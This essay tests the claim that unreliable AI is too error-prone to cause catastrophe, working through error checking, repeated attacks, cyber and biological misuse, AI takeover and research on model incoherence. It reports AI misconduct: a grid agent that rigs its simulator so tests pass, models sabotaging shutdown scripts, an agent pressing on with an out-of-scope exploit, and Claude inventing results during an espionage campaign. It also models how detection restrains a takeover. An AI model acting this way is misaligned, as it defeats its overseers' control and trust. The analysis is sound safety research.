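An outside check can catch an error that every vote shares. Tests can expose errors in a program, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. If a step fails the check, the system can discard it and try again.

Suppose a step goes wrong with probability $e$, a check catches a proportion $d$ of the errors, and the system repeats the step until the check accepts it. If the check never rejects correct work and every retry is a fresh attempt, the chance that the accepted step is wrong is

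$$\frac{e(1-d)}{1-ed}.$$

With a 10% error rate per step and no checking, a system has about a 0.003% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If it retries each step where a check finds an error, a check that catches 90% of errors raises this chance to 33%, and one that catches 99% raises it to 89%. The retries add only about 11% more attempts, so a good check takes far fewer attempts than voting. If the system makes the same mistake on every retry, it gets stuck, but the failure is visible.

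A check catches only the errors it covers. Software tests miss faults that nobody thought to test for. Lean catches logical errors in a proof, but it does not check whether the theorem is the one somebody needed.

Going back can also help after the system has moved on from a mistake. Miranda suggests modelling a language model with a checker as a system that switches between being on track and off track. If at each step it has a 1% chance of going off track and a 20% chance of getting back, it will be on track about 95% of the time, whether the task has a hundred steps or a million. Miranda proposes testing this against the simple formula but does not report results.

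Early evidence from METR suggests that AI agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by GPT-4 with those of a newer model and found that GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that did not work, while the newer model was much better at adapting. Agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information that nobody had given them.

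People may recover from mistakes better than agents. In METR's original data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than a fifth of those that took around 12 hours. At a constant hourly failure rate, they would have completed less than 1% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord suggests they may have been better at correcting mistakes, but he adds that the data mix people of different ability, which also produces this pattern.

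An agent can recover from a mistake only if somebody can undo it. A coding agent can return to a saved version of a program, but it cannot take back an email or restore a database that has no backup. Undoing mistakes is therefore least useful for consequential judgements, which matter most to the unreliability argument. An agent could still make many preparatory steps reversible, for instance by practising on a copy.

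### Experiments on long execution

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks because they cannot work out what to do or because they make mistakes in doing it. They gave the models the necessary knowledge and a complete plan, so the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at simple tasks when the tasks became long enough.

A model was also more likely to make a mistake when its context, the record of the conversation that it reads before each answer, already contained mistakes of its own. The length of the record did not fully explain this. The simple formula is therefore too optimistic, because it treats errors as independent. Larger models were just as prone to repeated errors of this kind, but letting a model reason at length before answering reduced the effect and allowed it to carry out much longer tasks in one go.

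*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports the most striking result in the other direction. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require 1,048,575 moves. To have even a 50% chance of making them all correctly, a system needs an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves, and no language model is that accurate by itself.

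The researchers split the puzzle into single moves and gave each move to a separate agent. They discarded answers with signs of trouble and kept asking for votes until one answer was ahead of the others by a set number, $k$. If there are only two candidate answers and each vote is wrong with probability $q$, the wrong answer wins with probability

$$\frac{q^k}{q^k + (1-q)^k}.$$

With $q$ at 1% and a lead of three votes, a wrong move would win the vote about once in a million moves, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without error. A lead of four raises that chance to 99% and takes only about four votes per move. A small increase in the number of votes can therefore offset a very large increase in the length of the task. Giving each agent a single move may also have avoided the problem that Sinha and colleagues found, because a fresh context contains no record of earlier mistakes.

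The puzzle is unusually well suited to this method. The position of the disks contains everything an agent needs to choose the next move, and a simple rule determines the best one. Correct answers are therefore identical, so a computer can count them as votes for the same move. Illegal moves are obvious, and a short program can check the whole solution by replaying it. Solving the puzzle doesn't require deciding what the goal is, interpreting conflicting evidence or guessing what another person will do.

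Most long projects do not divide up so neatly. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new problem. METR would not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because an agent could solve them in any order or all at once. An agent debugging a system has to remember what it has tried, and different agents may propose different repairs that would all work, which makes it harder to choose one by counting votes. But the agent can still run the system after each repair to see whether the fault has gone.

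### What cannot be checked cheaply

An error-prone system would therefore not necessarily fail at a long plan. It has the best chance of succeeding at work that it can easily check and repeat. Software is the clearest case, and it includes some dangerous work, such as breaking into computers. An attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked.

The claim is strongest where only judgement can check the result. During the Gulf War, no test could have shown an American commander, before the bombing, whether the Iraqi plant with the baby-milk sign made milk or weapons. Asking a second AI system would help only if it did not share the first one's misunderstanding. A plan to take control from people who would resist it depends on many such questions, such as whether an official has become suspicious or whether an ally will keep a promise. The system often learns the answers late,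 and a wrong guess may alert the people it has to deceive, so it cannot simply try again.

The boundary between the two kinds of work can move. If an AI system could rehearse a decision in an accurate simulation, it could partly replace judgement with testing. Simulating a computer network is much easier than simulating a government's reaction, so the limit will probably weaken first in technical work.

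## When one success among many attempts is enough

An unreliable system can complete a long plan by catching its mistakes and going back. Someone using AI to do harm can often, more simply, start again from scratch. Premise 3 assumes that the system must get many judgements right on its own, but an attacker can supervise it and may need only one attempt in ten to succeed.

He is like the burglar trying door handles, who needs only one to open, whereas most useful work is more like running an airline. Suppose an AI system succeeds at a task 30% of the time and makes ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

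$$1-(1-0.3)^{10} \approx 0.97,$$

and the chance that all ten succeed is

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006,$$

or about 6 in a million. The same error rate would ruin the airline and suit the burglar very well.

The 97% figure is correct only if the attempts are independent, but attempts on the same target tend to fail for the same reason. The table keeps the average success rate at 30% and varies how much success depends on the target.

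| | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance on every target | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 60% chance on half the targets, none on the rest | 50% | 0.3% |
| Certain success on 30% of targets, none on the rest | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, ten attempts on one target are no more likely to produce a success than one attempt. An attacker who doesn't care whom he hits can raise his chance of at least one success back to 97% by trying ten random targets once each, but this doesn't help an attacker who wants to black out one particular city.

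Average success rates don't show which row applies. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware, in which the model succeeded 30% of the time on challenges of medium difficulty. At that average, ten attempts at each challenge could crack anywhere from 30% to 97% of them. The model never solved a challenge in the hardest tier, where extra attempts might well not have helped. On a separate set of 22 narrower challenges, it solved 20 at least once. One success per challenge is close to what an attacker needs, though it would be a lenient standard for a paying customer.

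### What restrains an attacker who can try again

Unreliability can still restrain an attacker if each attempt takes substantial resources, if other people notice the failures, if success is hard to recognise, or if the plan needs continued success.

The money and time each attempt takes matter because a system that succeeds with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average. At a 30% success rate, the average is a little over three attempts. Someone who pays $200 per attempt will hardly care, but someone who needs two months of laboratory work per attempt will take more than six months on average.

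Now suppose that each failure has a probability $a$ of alerting somebody who stops the attacker for good. If he otherwise keeps trying, his chance of ever succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)a}.$$

If an attacker keeps trying and half of his failures get him stopped, he eventually succeeds in 46% of cases with a system that works 30% of the time, and in 95% with one that works 90% of the time. If nobody ever notices a failure, he eventually succeeds with any system that has some chance of working on each attempt. Unreliability therefore protects people mainly when someone is watching for failures.

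An attacker also has to know which attempt worked. If a system succeeds 30% of the time and wrongly reports success after a third of its failures, only 56% of its reported successes are real. Testing a stolen password takes seconds, but finding out that a laboratory procedure has gone wrong can take weeks and may require knowledge the attacker lacks.

Many harmful plans need more than one success but can still work if some attempts fail. An attacker with an independent 30% chance of breaking into each of 30 targets has a 97% chance of breaking into at least five, but only a 0.2% chance of breaking into all five targets chosen beforehand. Staying hidden in a network for a year is even harder, since every day brings another chance of discovery.

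Three kinds of harm differ a good deal on these conditions.

| | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Seizure of control by an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are attempts costly? | Usually cheap | Yes, in time, equipment and materials | Yes, if failure leads to shutdown |
| Do others notice failures? | Depends on monitoring | Often not, if the work is private | Probably |
| Is success hard to recognise? | Usually not | Yes, for a novice | Often |
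| Does the plan need continued success? | Not for a break-in, but for lasting or widespread damage | Through many laboratory steps, some of them repeatable | Yes, against people who resist |
| How much does unreliability restrain it? | Little | Considerably for novices, less for experts | Most |

### Cyberattack

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The company detected the campaign in September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

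Claude's unreliability hindered the attackers. It often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check every result it claimed, so Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

But the attackers did not need full autonomy. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Under premise 2, supervision is supposed to keep people safe, but here it made the attack more effective by supplying the judgement that the system lacked.

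A few successes among 30 targets would be a very poor record for a commercial service, but a spy agency may think one success worth the whole effort. If an attempt on each target has a 10% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success among 30 targets is 96%.

Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, and it inferred the amount of human work from the pattern of requests. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers doubted the 90% figure. If they are right, people supplied more of the judgement than Anthropic thought.

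The sustained activity eventually exposed the campaign, and Anthropic banned the accounts. That safeguard is missing when an attacker uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring its use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, now estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best models, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks.

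AISI has also measured how often a model succeeds when it attacks the same network repeatedly. The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a small company, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model had finished 6 of 10 attempts.

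If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% completion rate would imply a 96.3% chance of success on each step, and a 60% rate would imply 98.4%. But each completion rate is based on only ten attempts, and their 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, so the difference could be due to chance.

Repeated attempts help on a network where some succeed and others fail. They would have helped much less on AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version of Mythos Preview could not complete because it kept getting stuck in the same sections. The later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

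By December 2026 the newest models no longer needed repeated attempts, even on a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model with a true success rate of 80% would get 12 out of 12 about 7% of the time, so these results don't establish near-perfect reliability. Help Net Security reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. Even if only one run in ten had worked, a success would have cost about $1,700.

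These tests leave out the condition that matters most for restraint, which is that being detected has consequences. Models attacking The Last Ones paid no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no security team responded to the attack. The tests therefore estimate $p$ in the formula above while holding $a$ at zero. The models in Zero Energy also ran without their usual safeguards, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. But more computing power or a human guide could improve the results, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling them "a floor, not a ceiling".

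Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

A break-in is far short of a catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the further steps, in which the harm spreads widely, people fail to stop it, and society fails to recover. They insist that each step needs its own argument, because blocking an essential one can interrupt the whole sequence. An attacker might need many simultaneous successes to get that far, in which case unreliability would again offer some protection.

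### Defenders get many attempts too

Defenders can also run a fallible system many times and keep whatever passes a test. The American defence research agency DARPA held a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final, the seven teams found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted (77%) and patched 43, at about $152 a fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. A year earlier, teams had found only 37% of the known flaws. Anthropic likewise used Claude extensively to analyse the data from its investigation of the espionage, even though Claude had given the attackers false information.

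A weakness of this reply is that an attacker may need only one of the 27 flaws that remained unpatched. But an intruder also has to avoid notice at every step, so defenders need to notice only one. If they had a 5% chance of noticing each of 32 steps, and those chances were independent, they would notice at least one step in 81% of attacks.

Independence between attempts matters as much for defenders as for attackers, because a monitoring system that cannot detect a particular technique will miss it every time. Someone must also act on an alert before the damage is done. Haigh advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, watch their systems continuously, and practise isolating and restoring them. An organisation that takes months to install a patch gains little from an AI system that found the flaw in an afternoon, and the published patch may help an attacker find the flaw too.

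### Biological weapons

Laboratory work meets more of the conditions for restraint. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests.

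Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked within the eight weeks, but only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

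The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. At 21 of the 22 stages the team monitored, a larger share of the group with language models got through. After the main analysis, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

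The models in the trial are also well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the trial was easier than a real project because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one continuous process.

Even if each novice is likely to fail, many may try. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of making a weapon, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 99%. Few people both want to cause mass death and have access to a suitable laboratory, so the real number of attempts may be very small, but low individual success rates are reassuring only while it stays small.

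Experts can reject bad advice, as the hackers in Anthropic's case did, but they also need less help. An unreliable model may therefore add most to the danger from people who know enough to spot its mistakes but not enough to do the work alone. Defenders against a new pathogen are also at a greater disadvantage than defenders in cybersecurity, because they can't protect a population by installing a patch within hours.

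### Seizure of control

Premise 3 fits an AI system that tries to take control for itself better than it fits misuse, because no human accomplice catches the system's mistakes. Sienicki and Sienicki include persistence and strategic competence among the conditions for this kind of catastrophe. Suppose such a system has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and half of its failures lead people to shut it down permanently. Its chance of ever succeeding is then only about 2%.

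That protection depends on people noticing failures and acting on them. If only one failure in a hundred led to a shutdown, the same system would eventually succeed about half the time.

Unreliability also offers less protection if some people want the system to succeed. A group planning a coup could use AI for surveillance, hacking and propaganda while its members made the difficult decisions. The AI would then only need to be good enough at the tasks the group gave it, and the group could discard its failures.

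## Whether an incompetent or incoherent system is harmless

An AI system that tried to seize control without human accomplices would have to supply all the judgement itself, so its errors would hold it back. But premise 3 also has to be true of accidents, where it implies that a system too incompetent to carry out a plan is too incompetent to cause a catastrophe.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the most careful mathematical argument for a version of the view that incompetent systems are harmless. They conclude that, under certain conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence".

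### Competence as the source of danger

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's preferences over outcomes are too complicated to write down in full, so the agent gets a simplified substitute, called a proxy, which might be a formula or a model of people's ratings. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the course of action with the highest expected score on the proxy. The objective is "consequentialist" because the proxy scores only the outcome, not how the agent reached it.

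Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two ignorant agents as benchmarks. One knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, like a humanoid robot that would fall over and lie there because an untrained neural network controls it. The other understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary goal. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. An outcome is catastrophic if the designer values it less than some threshold, set between the values of the outcomes these two agents achieve.

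The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent does nothing, people keep running the grid as before. If it acts at random, it may cause minor problems, but even getting a code change accepted would take considerable skill. Suppose instead that a superintelligent agent tries to minimise outages and pass regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens these limits to reduce shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. It scores very well on both goals, but the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

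A designer who discovered this trick could forbid it. The difficulty is that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance, and the main theorem puts a number on this. If the agent is to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{\varepsilon}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here $V$ is the threshold and $\varepsilon$ is roughly what an agent achieves by maximising an arbitrary goal. The remaining quantity, $p$, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome makes that chance highest. A small $p$ means that the designer has to specify many acceptable outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

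If $V$ is 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $p$ is one in a billion, the designer must supply about 9 billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about one's preferences, but it would fit on a phone. Marklund and colleagues have far more extreme values in mind, which would require millions or billions of terabytes. How alarming the theorem is depends on $V$, $\varepsilon$ and $p$, which nobody has measured for a real task.

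The proof also assumes that the designer's opinion of one outcome reveals nothing about her opinion of any other. An agent that learned she hated one blackout would have no idea whether she would mind the next. A second theorem assumes that the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. People and language models generalise much more widely. Both theorems also assume that the designer sets the objective once, at the start. An agent that kept asking what she wanted would need less information in advance.

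Another of their results, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents with limited capabilities. Even if the proxy contains very little information, some combination of proxy and restraint produces better results than the ignorant agent that falls over. The theorem shows that such a combination exists, but not how to find it.

The restraint in the theorem keeps the agent's behaviour close to behaviour that is already harmless, much as developers do when they stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. Error-prone systems are limited too, but frequent mistakes don't have this effect. An agent that often misreads its instructions may end up far from anything harmless, so the theorem gives the unreliability argument less support than it seems to.

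### When ignorance does harm

Marklund and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe no higher than the value of the best uninformed behaviour, which makes that behaviour safe by definition. The theorems therefore do not prove that random behaviour is safe. The substantial assumption is that an agent that knows nothing will leave the world roughly as it found it. This is plausible for a robot lying on a laboratory floor, but it depends on the agent's surroundings.

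The argument that an incompetent or incoherent system is harmless fails if people have stopped doing the system's work themselves. An idle coding agent does no harm while human operators are running the grid, but it causes a blackout if the utility has dismissed them. The argument also fails if nobody filters what the agent does. Random code changes are harmless when a reviewer rejects them, but an overloaded reviewer may let some through. Finally, it fails if the surroundings are fragile. A robot that falls over is more dangerous if it is carrying a flask of smallpox.

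Software can do damage without being competent. In August 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in a power grid control room in Ohio. The operators did not realise that their power lines were failing, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. The operators depended on the alarm software, so its failure was harmful even though it was not pursuing any objective.

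Today's language models are not ignorant in the paper's sense either, because they know a great deal about the world. But they can write a code change that a reviewer will accept and still fail to see what it will do. Suppose reviewers accept 1% of the changes that a very poor agent proposes, and half of the accepted changes are dangerous. Then 0.5% of its proposals end in a dangerous change. If reviewers accept 60% of a fairly good agent's changes, and 5% of those are dangerous, the share rises to 3%. If they accept 95% of an excellent agent's changes, and 0.1% of those are dangerous, it falls to about 0.1%. These figures are invented, but they show how the risk of accidents could be greatest at a middling level of ability, because people may let a system act before its judgement is good enough.

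The theorems therefore support premise 3 when an AI pursues the wrong goal, because it needs competence to cause a catastrophe that way. They give the premise little support when the harm is accidental. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether their results apply to systems like today's, which stop training before release and may not be maximising anything.

### Random mistakes and consistent ones

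Whether AI systems behave as if they were maximising something is partly an empirical question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail because they consistently do the wrong thing or because they do different things on different runs. They borrowed a standard tool from statistics, which splits a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

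Bias is the part that repeated runs have in common, and variance is the scatter between runs. A rifle with bent sights has a high bias, because its shots all land in the same wrong place. A rifle in shaky hands has a high variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Suppose a model writes a program many times, and each version scores 1 if it passes a given test and 0 if it fails. The target score is 1. If a proportion $q$ of the versions pass, the average score is $q$, so the squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$. These add up to the failure rate, $1-q$.

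| Runs passed | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a single test of this kind, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that nearly always succeeds has nearly the highest possible error-incoherence, because its rare failures are exceptions to what it normally does. For a set of tests, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error. A model that always passes half the tests and always fails the others has an error-incoherence of 0%, while a model with an even chance of passing each test has an error-incoherence of 50%.

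The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as how it would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 responses to each question.

The clearest finding was that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Questions that take longer tend to be harder, so the team also compared different runs on the same question. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much less consistent in their errors. Telling a model to reason for longer had a much weaker effect, and usually slightly reduced the share of error that came from variance.

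Model size had a less clear effect. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions it tended to rise with size, although the team calls that trend noisy. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but on hard questions their bias fell faster than their variance. Bias also fell faster than variance when the team trained small models of increasing size from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As size increased, the models improved faster at identifying the right target than at reaching it reliably.

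Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents and are less likely to resemble the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They reason that it is hard to make a system act as an optimiser, and that variance builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. Averaging many answers works well on a quiz, but an agent usually can't reset the world and try again. The blog post about the paper, quoted in the critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but is distracted by French poetry while the reactor melts down.

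If this forecast is right, it supports premise 3 for takeover but undermines it for accidents. An AI that keeps losing track of its goal is unlikely to outmanoeuvre a government, but it can let a reactor melt down. The blog post itself warns that "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI".

The forecast also has an exception that brings it closer to the view of Marklund and colleagues. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, so they could not test what happens when developers train a model for the wrong objective. They worry that in such cases, like that of the grid agent loosening the safety limits, the flawed objective would come to cause most of the errors as models improved and their other errors shrank.

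### Disputes about incoherence

The critique, by a forum user called RobertM, disputes both the trend with model size and its meaning. He points out that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, it fell on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. He also objects to the measure itself, because a model with tiny errors could have an error-incoherence of nearly 100%, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

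Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a model whose small remaining error was nearly all variance would be much better to have. He thinks simple measurements, extended to larger models, will predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He may be right that random errors are preferable to consistent ones of the same size, but that depends on the error. By this measure, a model that disabled a safety system in one run out of ten would have an error-incoherence of 90%, even though one such run might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

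Another reply from the paper's side conceded that the write-up had overstated some of the implications, and suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the team had studied. It also mentioned a kind of coherence they had not studied, whether a model's errors within a single run are consistent with each other. This kind matters more for an AI trying to take control, because an agent might pursue a harmful goal in only a few of its runs but pursue it steadily throughout each of those. In the July 2026 attack on the software platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, one agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope and that it should continue anyway, according to Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*.

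The finding that longer reasoning goes with more inconsistency is better supported, but people disagree about what follows from it. A post entitled *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are also consistent with conclusions other than the paper's. Comparing runs on the same question shows that difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, but it does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer because that run has already gone wrong.

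*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem that affects most research of this kind. A perfectly coherent person may answer the same question differently on different days because the question is ambiguous or she doesn't mind which answer she gives. In an earlier experiment, models often sabotaged a script that was meant to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The resistance largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that accepting shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. Claude Sonnet 4's inconsistent answers about being disconnected may have a similar explanation.

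To rule out both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had clearly desirable answers. They asked each model every question 20 times and used another model to sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including recent ones, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. All 20 answers fell into the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The test is designed to catch only glaring contradictions, so it does not prove that these models are coherent. But when the team reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI*, most conventional measures of consistency improved with model size.

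Models that researchers had trained to misbehave did much worse. One that had learned to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself. Another had learned a set of harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography, and it was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?". Graham and colleagues doubt that researchers can learn much from such models about an AI with a stable bad goal. The models are still a useful warning about accidents, because a model doesn't need a consistent identity to write code that attackers can exploit.

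The age of the evidence also matters. Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and the newest models they tested came out that spring. Agents can now work on much longer tasks, which is hard to do without staying on course. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that the models of 2025 became less consistent the longer they worked, but weak evidence of how much this would hinder an AI system now.

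### Mediocre AI with wide access

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), Gary Marcus wrote that in the near term he was worried about "mediocre AI", not superintelligent machines, by which he meant AI that is unreliable but widely used and has access to the outside world. He thought power mattered more than intelligence, and that power often comes down to access. He gave the example that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

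Several of the dangers Marcus listed, such as fraud and terrorist propaganda, are forms of misuse. But the idiot with the codes is a counterexample to premise 3. Other people made the long series of correct judgements when they built the missiles and the launch system, so he can cause a catastrophe with one bad decision.

Access also affects how often mistakes happen, because each decision is another chance for an error to get past supervisors. If a new version makes a tenth as many errors per decision, and people respond by giving it a hundred times as many decisions, ten times as many errors get through even if supervision is as good as before. Großmann makes the general point that even a very small failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times.

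Marcus did not claim to know how likely a disaster was, and he thought that even a very bad one might not wipe out humanity. His argument is weaker as a forecast than as a counterexample, because people would not give the nuclear codes to a system they considered incompetent. The more realistic danger is an unreliable system that seems competent to the people who give it access.

This could happen to a whole society gradually. Suppose firms replace engineers, doctors and air traffic controllers with cheap AI systems whose work looks good to anyone outside the profession. The remaining experts spend their time repairing the mistakes. Fewer young people train for these jobs, so after a generation hardly anyone can tell good work from bad. Officials ask one AI to modernise the country's missile warning system, a second to check the design and a third to report on whether it is safe. All three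 approve the design, and the warning system later reports an attack that isn't happening.

This scenario requires neither superintelligence nor a hostile goal. A well-meaning system could cause it by being worse at its job than people believed, and improvements in AI would not prevent it if people's trust grew faster than the systems' ability. But society would have to ignore many warnings. Patients, passengers and tenants would suffer from the mistakes long before any missile launch, and they can sue, vote and buy from somebody else. Those responses would have to fail in nearly every field for years for the catastrophe to happen.

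### What would turn local accidents into a catastrophe

Most mistakes do limited harm. A wrong refund costs an airline some money, and a bad diagnosis harms one patient. Even a million such errors a year would be a serious social problem but not a catastrophe in the sense used here. To cause a catastrophe, errors would have to spread, happen together, or involve equipment so dangerous that a single error is enough.

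In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small errors are bound to lead to serious accidents eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody fully foresees and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. His leading example was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open in 1979. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

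Each of those errors was minor and understandable, and no one involved was pursuing a bad goal. Perrow also warned that safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact. On this view, having a second AI system check the first is not always an improvement. Other researchers have found that air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews run tightly coupled systems with very few accidents because they train constantly and routinely report small mistakes. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held, so very little radiation escaped.

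AI agents could strengthen both of Perrow's features, because they increasingly respond to each other and act faster than people can follow. Großmann describes how a feedback loop can amplify an error in a much simpler system. A program that predicts crime sends more police to an area, the police record more crimes there, and those records lead the program to send even more police. The loop can run out of control even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Such loops can do serious and lasting harm to the people they affect, though it is hard to see how this one could cause mass death.

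Errors can also coincide without spreading, if many organisations rely on the same model. Suppose 10,000 hospitals, power stations and water companies each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten will happen each year, and the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million. If all 10,000 use the same model and every failure comes from a flaw they share, the average is still ten a year, but there are no failures in 999 years out of 1,000, and in the remaining year all 10,000 happen at once. Emergency services that can cope with ten separate failures could not handle that many together.

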